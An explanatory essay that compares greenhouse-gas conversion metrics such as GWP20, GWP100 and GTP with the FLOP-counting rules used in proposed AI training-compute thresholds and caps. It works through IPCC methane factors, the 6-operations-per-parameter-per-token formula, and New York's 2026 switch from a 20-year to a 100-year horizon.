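# Global warming potential and FLOP equivalence: how a conversion rule decides what a cap restricts

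## Why a cap needs a common unit

Global warming potential (GWP) is a number that lets a regulator express an amount of methane or any other greenhouse gas as an amount of carbon dioxide (CO2). Greenhouse gases absorb heat from the Earth's surface and warm the air around them. Climate treaties and laws need such a number because they often set one limit for several gases together.

Proposals to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) run into a similar difficulty. They state the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform to train a model. Chips can perform these operations in several formats, which differ in speed and precision. FLOP equivalence is the question of how many operations in one format should count as one operation in another. The two subjects have separate literatures, and comparing them is only an analogy, useful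 mainly because climate lawmakers have worked for decades on a problem that AI regulators have only begun to face.

In *Emission Equivalence Metrics*, a note for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, DeLessio imagines a dairy farm that emits 3,000 tonnes of CO2 and 150 tonnes of methane a year. The sum of the two, 3,150 tonnes, doesn't measure the farm's effect on warming, because a tonne of methane absorbs much more heat than a tonne of CO2 but stays in the air for only about 12 years on average. If each tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2, the farm's total is 7,200 tonnes. If it counts as 84, the total is 15,600. Both factors come from the same scientific assessment, but the first adds up the heat over 100 years and the second over 20. New York State typically requires a facility to report its emissions once they reach 10,000 tonnes, and it uses the factor of 84, so this farm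 would have to report. With the factor of 28, it would be exempt.

Suppose a training run, the process that produces an AI model, performs 9 × 10^23 operations on 8-bit numbers and 3 × 10^23 on 16-bit numbers (10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros). Bits are the binary digits in which a chip stores each number, and using fewer of them makes arithmetic faster but less precise. If every operation counts as one, the total is 1.2 × 10^24. If an 8-bit operation counts as half because it handles half as many bits, the total is 7.5 × 10^23. The run would therefore exceed a limit of 10^24 under the first rule but not under the second.

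### The general form of a conversion

Both sums have the same shape:

total = sum of (quantity × factor)

One item serves as the reference and has a factor of 1. For gases, the reference is CO2, and the total is measured in CO2-equivalent (CO2e), the mass of CO2 that is equivalent to a given amount of another gas under the chosen metric. UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a page from the secretariat of the UN climate convention, writes each term of the sum as a metric multiplied by an emission. For computing, the reference is usually the 16-bit operation.

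A conversion factor combines a measurement, a quantity used to compare the items, and a choice about what matters. For methane, scientists measure how strongly the gas absorbs heat and how quickly it leaves the air. A GWP compares gases by the heat they trap over a set number of years, so a factor of 28 means that one kilogram of methane traps as much heat over a century as 28 kilograms of CO2. The two amounts differ in other ways, including how much they warm the surface in any given year. Whether the law should count heat over a century is a judgement that no further measurement of methane could settle. The UNFCCC page states that metrics do not define policy goals, and that the best metric depends on which aspects of climate change matter most for the application.

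An 8-bit operation can be measured in at least as many ways, such as by the bits it handles, the chip time it uses, or how much it contributes to what the finished model can do. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses the last of these. It recommends a factor of 1 at every precision on the grounds that the number of operations is the primary driver of capability, though it concedes that the workload on the machine may differ. A regulator who wanted to limit hardware use would have reason to choose a different factor based on the same facts.

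The conversion factor also determines how much of one gas or operation can replace another under a cap. If a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2, an emitter can cut one tonne of methane, emit 28 more tonnes of CO2 and report the same total. Similarly, if an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit operation, a developer can replace one 16-bit operation with two 8-bit ones without changing the total. If those two improve the model more than the one they replaced, the developer can train a stronger model under the same cap.

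### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent packed into a fixed number of bits. *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this covers even storing a number, which the usual estimates leave out, and it does not specify how many bits the number has.

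FLOP counts the floating-point operations performed, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or cluster of chips performs them. The two abbreviations are often confused, but a limit on FLOP/s restricts the machines someone may run, and a limit on FLOP restricts how much computation they may do with them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running it at full speed for a week yields 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Training never reaches full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation, and *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, suggests assuming 30 per cent for large language models. At that rate, a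 thousand A100s would need about 18 weeks to perform 10^24 operations, compared with just over five weeks at full speed.

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which repeats one step: multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Chips usually carry out this multiply-accumulate as a single instruction. Epoch AI counts it as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, because chip makers' peak figures do the same, but some profilers (programs that tally the operations of other programs) count it as one. Two engineers could therefore report FLOP counts for the same run that differ by a factor of two, even without accounting for how many bits each number has. Two operations is the usual convention, and the one to assume unless a source states otherwise.

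### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers rarely need to tally operations one by one. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most language models a short formula gives the total number of operations, known as training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the model reads a token and makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations per parameter. According to Epoch AI, it takes twice as much because the backward pass has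 to compute how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of every layer, and each of these calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the same formula to companies that must estimate their training compute under the AI Act. In one example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Tokens count each time they are used in training, so in another example, 61 billion tokens used 164 times count as about 10 trillion.

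The 6 is an approximation that can fail, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in its context (the text the model considers at once). Kaplan and colleagues' expressions for a model of standard shape imply that the ratio of omitted to counted work is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). With a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, the omitted work is about 5 per cent of the counted work. With a context of 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,000, it is a third larger than the counted work.

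The European Commission restricts the formula to "large" models for this reason, but seems to have copied the condition wrongly. Kaplan and colleagues require the model's width to exceed a twelfth of the context length, whereas the guidelines apply that threshold to its number of parameters, so any model with a billion parameters passes at any context length now in use. A company that relied on the footnote when training at very long contexts could undercount its compute by more than half, although the guidelines allow an error of only 30 per cent. Developers tend to keep their longest contexts for a short late stage of training, so the error over a whole run would usually be much smaller.

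### Caps and thresholds

Laws and proposals use training compute to set thresholds and caps, and a counting error has far more serious consequences under a cap. A threshold triggers duties. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider may contest the classification, and may keep training and selling the model as long as it meets these duties.

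A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. The fullest draft of one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Unlike the EU's threshold, which is law, this cap is a proposal, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. It is also ten times lower than the EU's threshold, so a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under the draft but would not trigger the EU's presumption.

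Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, since the compute used for the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. They are discussing thresholds, which they recommend as an initial filter, with closer evaluation of the model to decide what safeguards it needs. The argument is a good one for a filter. If the count is somewhat too high, a company carries out an evaluation it could have skipped, and if it is too low, growth in compute soon brings the next model into scope.

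The argument does not apply to a cap. Training compute stops growing at the limit, and developers have every reason to train right up to it, so a factor of two in the count would decide whether many runs are legal. No later evaluation corrects the count either. The MIRI draft treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and it lets member states respond with measures that range from sanctions to, as a last resort, military force. A disagreement over whether an 8-bit operation counts as a half or as one should not trigger that clause.

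The analogy with emissions caps is imperfect because those caps commonly limit the total from many emitters, who can trade allowances with each other. The draft treaty's cap applies to each run separately, so a developer can substitute one kind of operation for another only within its own design.

### Where a counting rule can move the total

A counting rule is the full set of choices that turns a training run into one number. The total can change with the conversion factor the rule applies, what the rule leaves out, and when someone revises the factor.

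Leaving something out of the count gives it a conversion factor of zero, though it seldom looks like a conversion. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude operations that a chip repeats only to save memory, and those used for versions of a model that the developer later discarded. The European Commission also excludes the repeated operations, but it includes the work of generating private training data even when the developer discards most of that data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the work of generating all 100 counts.

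Revision matters because the science and the machines change while the legal text does not. New York's climate law still requires the methane factor from an older assessment, as DeLessio points out, although newer values exist. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which changes the limit but not the conversion factors. Changing the factors is equivalent to changing the limit only if they all change by the same proportion, since halving every factor has the same effect as doubling the limit. Changing the factor for one kind of operation tightens or loosens the limit only for runs that use that operation.

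The MIRI draft has different procedures for changing the FLOP limits and the definition of a FLOP, which contains the conversion rule. The head of its technical body could change the limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The draft does not list the definition among the things open to such emergency changes. The definition would go through the ordinary process, in which the technical body makes an update that either government can veto, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. If a new number format made the old conversion factor badly wrong, the quick remedy would be to lower the limit for every run, including those that never used the format.

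## How global warming potential is calculated, and what the time horizon does

The dairy farm's two totals, 7,200 and 15,600 tonnes of CO2e, come from the same formula with different time horizons. The time horizon is the number of years over which scientists add up the heat that a gas traps, so GWP20 covers 20 years and GWP100 covers 100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, publishes the standard values, most recently in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021).

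### From a kilogram of gas to a factor

The calculation starts with radiative forcing, the change a gas makes to the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. A gas's radiative efficiency is the forcing from one extra part per billion of that gas in the air. The IPCC puts it at 0.00057 watts per square metre for methane and 0.0000133 for CO2, so a molecule of methane traps about 43 times as much heat as a molecule of CO2. Methane molecules are also lighter, so a kilogram of methane contains 2.75 times as many molecules as a kilogram of CO2. Kilogram for kilogram, methane therefore traps nearly 120 times as much heat as CO2 while both are in the air.

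Almost a third of methane's global warming potential comes from indirect effects. Methane takes part in chemical reactions that produce ozone in the lower atmosphere and water vapour higher up. Both trap heat, and the IPCC attributes that heat to the methane.

The next step is to calculate how much of a pulse, one kilogram of gas released all at once, stays in the air over time. Chemical reactions destroy a roughly constant proportion of the remaining methane each year. Methane's lifetime is 11.8 years, which means that 37 per cent of the pulse is left after that time. About 18 per cent is left after 20 years, 1 to 2 per cent after 50, and almost nothing after 100. CO2 has no single lifetime, because plants, soils, oceans and rocks absorb it at very different speeds, so the IPCC takes its decline from a comparison of carbon-cycle models. The IPCC's figures imply that, on average, about 71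 per cent of a CO2 pulse is in the air during the first 20 years and about 52 per cent during the first 100.

GWP compares the forcing from the two pulses, added up from the moment of release to the time horizon H:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ F_CO2(t) dt

F(t) is the radiative forcing t years after the release of one kilogram. For a gas with a single lifetime τ, the upper integral has a simple solution:

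∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt = A × τ × (1 − e^(−H/τ))

A is the forcing from one kilogram at the moment of release. Raising the concentration of methane by one part per billion takes about 2.83 billion kilograms, so A is 0.00057 divided by 2.83 billion, or about 0.201 trillionths of a watt per square metre. With a lifetime of 11.8 years, the integral is:

- over 20 years: 0.201 × 11.8 × 0.816 = 1.94
- over 100 years: 0.201 × 11.8 × 1.000 = 2.37

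Both results are in trillionths of a watt-year per square metre. Methane's total grows by only 22 per cent between year 20 and year 100, because most of the gas has gone by year 20. The supplement to the IPCC chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* gives CO2's totals as 0.0243 over 20 years and 0.0895 over 100. Dividing methane's totals by these gives a factor of about 80 over 20 years and about 26.5 over 100.

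The IPCC's own factors are slightly higher because they include the carbon-cycle response. When methane warms the planet, land and oceans release some CO2, and the IPCC adds the heat trapped by that CO2 to methane's total. This raises the total by about 2 per cent over 20 years and 5 per cent over 100.

| Time horizon | Methane, heat per kilogram | CO2, heat per kilogram | Methane's GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
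| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 7.95 |

### What the horizon changes

Methane's factor falls by about two-thirds between 20 and 100 years because CO2's total effect grows 3.7 times over that period, while methane's barely grows. In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the IPCC notes that after about five decades nearly all further change in methane's factor comes from CO2.

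The horizon matters much less for gases that last about as long as CO2. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soil, has a lifetime of 109 years and a factor of 273 over both 20 and 100 years. PFC-14, an industrial gas that lasts 50,000 years, has a factor of about 5,300 over 20 years and 7,400 over 100. A regulator who moved from a 100-year to a 20-year horizon would nearly triple the weight of methane, leave that of nitrous oxide unchanged and cut that of PFC-14 by more than a quarter. Under a cap, an emitter who cut a tonne of methane could then release about 81 extra tonnes of CO2 instead of 28.

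### How certain the values are

The IPCC gives wide ranges for these factors. For methane from biological sources such as cattle, the 100-year factor is 27.0 ± 11 and the 20-year factor is 79.7 ± 25.8, where each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. According to the IPCC's breakdown, uncertainty about how CO2 behaves contributes the most to the 100-year range, at 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for methane's radiative efficiency and 14 per cent each for its lifetime and its effects on other gases. The total is about 40 per cent, less than the sum, because independent errors partly cancel. An error in the CO2 term would shift every other gas's factor by the same proportion.

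The two ranges for the dairy farm's methane factor do not overlap. Over 100 years, the factor could be anywhere from 16 to 38, which would put the farm's total between 5,400 and 8,700 tonnes. Over 20 years, it could be anywhere from 54 to 106, for a total between about 11,100 and 18,900 tonnes. New York's reporting threshold is 10,000 tonnes, so across the whole range of scientific uncertainty, the farm is exempt under the 100-year horizon and has to report under the 20-year horizon.

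Methane's factor also depends on where the gas came from, because most of its carbon turns into CO2 when it breaks down. The carbon in methane leaked from a gas well was underground, so the resulting CO2 is new to the atmosphere. A cow's methane gets its carbon from plants that recently took it out of the air, so the CO2 only replaces what they removed. The IPCC estimates that each kilogram of methane produces about 2.1 kilograms of CO2, so it gives fossil methane slightly higher factors, 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100.

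Some fossil methane gets the lower value. Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?*, a guide for people who compile emissions accounts, assigns 29.8 to fossil methane from leaks and industrial processes, but 27.0 to methane that escapes during fossil fuel combustion. The IPCC warns that emissions accounts may already include the CO2 from fossil methane, in which case using the higher value would count that carbon twice.

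### How the methane factor has moved

The IPCC has revised methane's factors in each assessment. The figures for the first four reports in this table come from the Offset Guide (2019), a handbook on carbon offsets.

| IPCC assessment | GWP20 of methane | GWP100 of methane |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1996) | 56 | 21 |
| Third (2001) | 62 | 23 |
| Fourth (2007) | 72 | 25 |
| Fifth (2013) | 84 | 28 |
| Sixth (2021), non-fossil | 79.7 | 27.0 |
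| Sixth (2021), fossil | 82.5 | 29.8 |

Between the second and fifth assessments, methane's 100-year factor rose by a third and its 20-year factor by half. In slides for the UNFCCC (2014), the climate scientist Jan Fuglestvedt attributed the latest rise partly to an increase in methane's estimated lifetime, from 12 to 12.4 years, and to a larger estimated effect on ozone. He also noted that the CO2 reference value changes. As CO2 builds up in the air, each additional kilogram traps less heat than the last, so another gas's factor can rise even if nothing about that gas has changed. The IPCC cites an estimate that the total heat a kilogram of CO2 traps over 100 years could fall by up to 23 per cent in a future with very high emissions.

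The fifth and sixth assessments both give methane a 100-year factor of about 28, but they count different things. The fourth assessment had included the carbon-cycle response in CO2's total but not in methane's, which probably understated methane's factor. The fifth assessment gave methane's factor both ways, 28 without the response and 34 with it, and the IPCC thought the higher figure was probably the better estimate. By 2021 newer models suggested a smaller response, because land and oceans take back some of the released CO2 once the warming fades. The sixth assessment includes this smaller response in all its factors, and a shorter lifetime for methane helped bring the result back to about 28.

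A law that cites "the IPCC value" from 2013 could therefore mean either 28 or 34. Treating the two gases consistently was a clear improvement, but leaving the response out for both would also have been consistent. Marcus Sarofim and Michael Giordano, whose work on time horizons is discussed below, would do that to keep the metric simple.

### Where the 100 years came from

The IPCC introduced GWP in its first assessment, in 1990, as a simple way to illustrate the difficulties of comparing gases. It calculated values for 20, 100 and 500 years and offered the three horizons as "candidates for discussion" that "should not be considered as having any special significance". Governments later adopted the 100-year version under the UN climate convention and used it in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries.

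Nobody seems to have recorded a strong reason for choosing 100 years. Keith Shine, a climate scientist who has worked on emissions metrics for decades, asked in slides for the UNFCCC (2014) whether the Kyoto negotiators had simply taken the middle value. One early scientific assessment justified 100 years as a balanced representation of the different horizons, but this does little more than describe a middle value.

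The IPCC's fifth assessment stated that there is no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other horizons. It called the choice "a value judgement" because it depends on how much weight someone gives to effects at different times. The same report recommends using science to work out what each horizon implies. The sixth assessment declines to recommend any metric.

### Measuring temperature instead of heat

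The name "global warming potential" is misleading because the metric measures trapped heat, not warming. The IPCC acknowledged this in 2013 and suggested that "relative cumulative forcing index" would be more accurate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) points out that two sets of emissions with the same GWP-weighted total will not produce the same temperatures over time. If one country meets a target mainly by cutting methane and another meets the same target mainly by cutting CO2, the first will have prevented less warming by the end of the 100-year horizon.

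Global temperature-change potential (GTP) uses temperature as the quantity to compare. It is the warming that a pulse of gas causes in one chosen year, divided by the warming from the same mass of CO2 in that year:

GTP(H) = ΔT_gas(H) ÷ ΔT_CO2(H)

GWP adds up a gas's radiative forcing until year H, while GTP measures only the temperature change in year H. A kilogram of methane still causes some warming after the gas has gone, because the oceans store heat and release it slowly. The IPCC's figures show that this warming falls by more than half between year 50 and year 100, while the warming from CO2 falls by about 8 per cent. Methane's GTP therefore falls from about 11 at 50 years to 5.4 at 100, before any adjustment for where the gas came from.

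The 100-year GTP for non-fossil methane is 4.7, which would put the dairy farm's total at about 3,700 tonnes, roughly half its total under GWP100. Both calculations use the same horizon and differ only in the quantity they compare. Some governments have proposed GTP100 for climate policy because temperature is closer to what people care about, and using it would give methane less weight.

The extra step from heat to temperature makes the result less certain. The IPCC puts the uncertainty in methane's 100-year GTP at 83 per cent, twice that of its GWP100, because the calculation also has to model how the oceans take up heat and how strongly the climate responds. *Metrics for methane emissions* (2023), by Lorenz Moosmann and Anke Herold of the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, counts this uncertainty against using GTP to set priorities, along with the need to match the horizon to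 the date of the temperature target. If the target year stays fixed, the horizon shrinks as that year approaches, and methane's factor climbs. Using this rising factor would meet the target in that year at the lowest cost, but it would be a poor way to stay below the target afterwards.

### The case for 20 years

People who favour GWP20 want the law to put more weight on warming in the next few decades. Methane cuts work quickly, but GWP100 spreads their benefit over a century, most of which comes after the methane has gone. Advocates also fear tipping points, beyond which parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets, change in ways that are hard to reverse. They argue that if the world could cross one soon, early cooling is worth more than later cooling. Some also want to discourage natural gas use, because the gas is mostly methane and leaks from wells and pipes.

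The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather rejects these arguments, but some of his own figures help explain the appeal of GWP20. In *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2 is a terrible idea* (2026), he used a climate model to simulate cuts of one billion tonnes of CO2e a year for 20 years. This means cutting 33.6 million tonnes of methane a year under GWP100, but only 12.1 million under GWP20. The table compares the cooling from each methane cut with the cooling from a cut of one billion tonnes of CO2 a year.

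| Methane cut, sized by | Cooling in 2050 | Cooling in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| GWP100 | 3.6 times that of the CO2 cut | 40 per cent |
| GWP20 | 1.3 times that of the CO2 cut | 15 per cent |

If only the temperature in 2050 matters, GWP100 undervalues methane by a factor of more than three, and GWP20 is much closer to the right value. If only the temperature in 2100 matters, both metrics overvalue methane, GWP20 by a factor of nearly seven.

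Hausfather, writing in March 2026 during a dispute over whether New York should drop the 20-year horizon from its climate law, gives most weight to the later date. His main objection is that a higher factor for methane makes it cheaper to meet a CO2e target by cutting methane instead of CO2. The cooling from the methane cut fades, while the CO2 stays in the air and keeps warming the planet. Continuing the methane cuts for longer delays this outcome but does not prevent it. With GWP20, the methane option ends up warmer than the CO2 option after about 40 years, and with GWP100 after about 135.

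He replies that many tipping points depend on how long temperatures stay above a threshold as well as on whether they cross it, so a temporary reduction may only postpone the damage. He adds that the risk also depends on peak warming, which he expects in the second half of this century even if countries cut emissions ambitiously. Avoiding methane emissions today would make little difference to temperatures in 2070.

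These replies are persuasive against trading CO2 cuts for methane cuts. They are less persuasive against methane cuts made in addition to everything else, which Hausfather supports. They also depend on there being no important threshold within the next two or three decades. If there is one, a few decades of cooling could be quite valuable, even if it meant more warming later.

### Reading the horizon as a discount rate

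The discount rate is economists' standard way of expressing how much less a future harm counts than a present one. At 3 per cent a year, damage worth $103 next year counts as $100 today, and damage a century away counts for about a twentieth of its value. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, worked out which discount rate each time horizon implies.

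They began with a pulse of methane and an equal mass of CO2, and calculated how much each would warm the planet in every year until 2500. They converted the warming into economic damage, which they assumed to grow with the size of the economy and with the square of the temperature rise. They then discounted the damage at a given rate and divided methane's total by CO2's. This ratio is itself a conversion factor, so they could find the time horizon at which methane's GWP equals it.

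Sarofim and Giordano calculated the discount rate that each time horizon implies under 972 combinations of assumptions about emissions, economic growth and the climate. GWP100 matched a rate of 3.3 per cent, with half of the results between 2.7 and 4.1. GWP20 matched 12.6 per cent, with half between 11.1 and 14.6. The US government has evaluated regulations using rates of 3 and 7 per cent, which correspond to horizons of about 118 and 38 years. Sarofim and Giordano knew of no published climate analysis that used a rate as high as the one GWP20 implies.

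Hausfather bases his case on this result, and he is right that few people who campaign for GWP20 would accept a 12 per cent discount rate if asked directly. But he mistakenly understates his point when he writes that, at this rate, a harm 100 years away counts for 2 per cent as much as the same harm today. A 12 per cent rate reduces the weight of a harm to 2 per cent after about 35 years, and to about a thousandth of 1 per cent after 100 years.

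The match between GWP100 and a 3 per cent discount rate depends heavily on economic growth. A richer world has more to lose from each degree of warming, so growth makes later damage larger and shifts weight towards CO2. When Sarofim and Giordano held the size of the economy constant, GWP100 matched a rate of only 1.2 per cent. Earlier studies that did not tie damage to the size of the economy also found lower rates. The rate for GWP20 varies too. Hausfather cites a 2019 paper by Mallapragada and Mignone that also matches GWP100 to 3 per cent, but places GWP20 somewhere above 7 per cent.

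The method also assumes that damage rises smoothly with temperature, so it leaves out tipping points, the main worry of many who favour GWP20. Sarofim and Giordano tested a related idea, that fast warming is harmful in itself. Including this harm made little difference in most scenarios. In a low-emissions future, however, it shortened the horizon that matches a 3 per cent discount rate from 94 years to 54, which neither GWP20 nor GWP100 fits well.

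A discount rate only approximates a time horizon. GWP20 gives full weight to heat trapped in year 19 and none to heat trapped in year 21, and nobody values the future that way. GWP100 has the same abrupt cutoff, but by year 100 methane's effect is over and the remaining dispute is about CO2.

In some economic models, the choice of time horizon matters less than the argument implies. Sarofim and Giordano describe one study in which the cost of meeting a climate target in 2100 differed by no more than 4 per cent between GWP20 and GWP100. In such models, methane cuts tend to be either cheap, like fixing leaks and capturing gas from landfills, or expensive, like reducing emissions from cattle. Under either factor, a moderate carbon price is enough to justify the cheap cuts but few of the expensive ones. However, the study stopped in 2100, so it left out most of the long-term harm from choosing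 methane cuts over CO2 cuts. A model that looks for the cheapest path also reveals little about the effect on a dairy farm that becomes subject to a reporting law when the factor changes.

### The case for 100 years, and its limits

Moosmann and Herold recommend GWP100 for deciding which emissions to cut first because it covers a long period and has a well-established scientific basis. GWP20 leaves out all effects after 20 years, so a country's total calculated with it is less informative about the middle of the century. They also want a metric to stay stable over planning periods of about 50 years, and they ask anyone who uses a metric other than GWP100 to state which sectors would benefit from it.

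Changing the time horizon cannot make GWP account for the different ways that steady methane and CO2 emissions affect temperature. Steady methane emissions keep the amount of methane in the air roughly constant and add little further warming, while steady CO2 emissions keep increasing the amount of CO2 in the air. The IPCC reports that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over the source's first 20 years. GWP* is meant to correct both errors by responding mainly to changes in the rate of emissions.

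Many national climate plans give a single total in CO2e without saying how much of it is methane, which makes their effect on temperature ambiguous. For plans that limit warming to 2°C, the IPCC estimates that this could leave up to 0.17°C of uncertainty, about a fifth of the warming still to come in those scenarios.

### Reporting both values

Ilissa Ocko of the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, and her co-authors proposed always reporting the 20-year and 100-year GWP values together. Environmental Defense Fund's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential* compares the pair to a blood pressure reading, where either number alone would be incomplete. The group thinks that GWP100 hides methane's near-term effect and that GWP20 used alone can exaggerate its long-term role. Ocko takes no position on whether the near term or the long term matters more,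 but she wants decision-makers to see the trade-off between them.

Two values are useful for making a decision, but a legal limit has to produce one result. The dairy farm's totals fall on either side of New York's threshold, and the state would still have to say which one counts. It could set a separate threshold for each horizon and require a report from any facility that exceeds either. That would be workable, but the state would have to choose two limits, and the stricter one would decide most cases.

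Hausfather prefers to avoid conversion and set separate targets for CO2 and for short-lived gases such as methane. Governments did something similar in the Montreal Protocol, which sets different limits for different groups of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. With separate targets, nobody can meet a CO2 target by cutting methane. This approach is less flexible, as Sarofim and Giordano point out. Emitters can no longer look for the cheapest cut across all gases, and a central authority has to decide how much of each gas to allow.

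## What the choice of factor has changed in climate law and carbon markets

Most governments have kept a single total in CO2e, so they must decide which conversion factors to use and when to replace them. These decisions have made the same emissions cuts look larger or smaller, and in one carbon market made a waste gas worth more than the product whose manufacture produced it.

### Fixed factors in the climate treaties

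According to the UNFCCC, an early decision under the climate convention allowed countries to use GWPs to express their emissions in CO2e but did not require it. The Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) made GWPs compulsory. Its Article 5 requires countries to use values that the IPCC had accepted and that governments had agreed on in Kyoto. These came from the IPCC's second assessment, which gave methane a factor of 21. Governments must review the factors regularly, but a revision applies only to targets they adopt afterwards.

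To see why that restriction matters, suppose a country emitted 60 million tonnes of CO2 and 2 million tonnes of methane in 1990, and has since halved its methane emissions without changing its CO2 emissions.

| Methane factor | Total in 1990 (million tonnes CO2e) | Total now | Cut since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (second assessment) | 102 | 81 | 20.6% |
| 25 (fourth assessment) | 110 | 85 | 22.7% |
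| 28 (fifth assessment) | 116 | 88 | 24.1% |

If the country had promised a cut of 22 per cent, it would miss its target with the first factor and meet it with the other two. The effect reverses for a country that cut CO2 instead. If it cut its CO2 from 80 million tonnes to 60 million and kept its methane at 1 million, its total cut would be 19.8 per cent with a factor of 21 and 18.5 per cent with a factor of 28. Raising the factor halfway through would help the first country and hurt the second, although neither had done anything differently.

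These percentages assume that the government recalculates the 1990 total with the new factor. A target written as a fixed number of tonnes does not adjust when the factor changes. If the first country had to stay below 85 million tonnes, it would comply with a total of 81 million but breach the limit with a total of 88 million.

This stability means that the official factor lags behind the science. The IPCC raised methane's factor to 25 in 2007, but countries still used 21 for Kyoto's first targets, which covered 2008 to 2012. Methane therefore counted for 16 per cent less than the IPCC's best estimate, and CO2 cuts looked more attractive by comparison. A draft decision from the UNFCCC (2011) adopted the fourth assessment's values for the next round of targets, while noting that the IPCC was still assessing the shortcomings of GWP. Another UNFCCC decision required developed countries to use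 the same values in their annual emissions accounts from 2015, by which time the IPCC had raised methane's factor to 28.

The rulebook for the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that succeeded Kyoto, follows the same approach. Countries report their totals using GWP100 values from the fifth assessment, or from a later one once governments agree to adopt it. In a 2022 UNFCCC decision, governments gave every country until the end of 2024 to start using the fifth assessment's values and agreed to consider an update by 2028. The sixth assessment came out in 2021, so its values will probably be several years old before any treaty uses them.

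The Paris rules specify an appendix table that gives methane a factor of 28 (UNFCCC, 2022). This rules out the fifth assessment's alternative of 34, and the rules also exclude the table's separate, higher value for fossil methane. A tonne of methane from a gas well therefore counts the same in national totals as a tonne from cattle. Countries may report other metrics, such as GTP, as supplementary information, but the official total uses GWP100.

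Governments also set fixed factors for their own accounts, at different dates. The California Air Resources Board's *Current California GHG Emission Inventory Data* still uses values from the IPCC's fourth assessment, so a tonne of methane counts as 25 tonnes of CO2 in the state's inventory but 28 in a report to the UN. New York counted it as 84 until 2026.

### New York changes its horizon

New York's 2019 climate law defined CO2e by a gas's effect over "an integrated twenty-year time frame after emission" (New York State Senate, *Section 75-0101*, 2020). On 26 May 2026 the state amended the law as part of its budget, and the current definition differs only in using a hundred-year period (Public.Law, *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 75-0101*). Neither definition gives a number for methane. Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law*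 (2026) puts methane's new factor at 27.9 if the state relies on the latest IPCC report.

The amendment should eventually bring the dairy farm that DeLessio described two months earlier below the reporting threshold of 10,000 tonnes. The farm's total is 15,600 tonnes under the old horizon and 7,200 under the new one.

The farm is still above the threshold for now, because the regulation that sets the threshold uses the old horizon. New York's environment department adopted the regulation in December 2025 and had not rewritten it by August 2026. Trinity Consultants' *NYSDEC Extends Part 253 GHG Reporting Deadlines Following CLCPA Amendments* (2026) explains that who must report still depends on a metric the statute has abandoned. On 31 July the department said it would amend the regulation and would not enforce some of its deadlines in the meantime. Firms now have until the end of 2027 to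 submit their first reports, which had been due on 1 June that year. The department gave no details or date for the amendment, according to the law firm Barclay Damon's alert *CLCPA Overhaul Met With Enforcement Letters, Not Regulatory Action* (2026).

A real dairy might instead face a threshold based on its quantity of waste, so a change in methane's factor would not affect it. Bracewell's *New York Adopts Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), another law firm's summary, describes separate thresholds of this kind for farms that store liquid manure or treat it in digesters.

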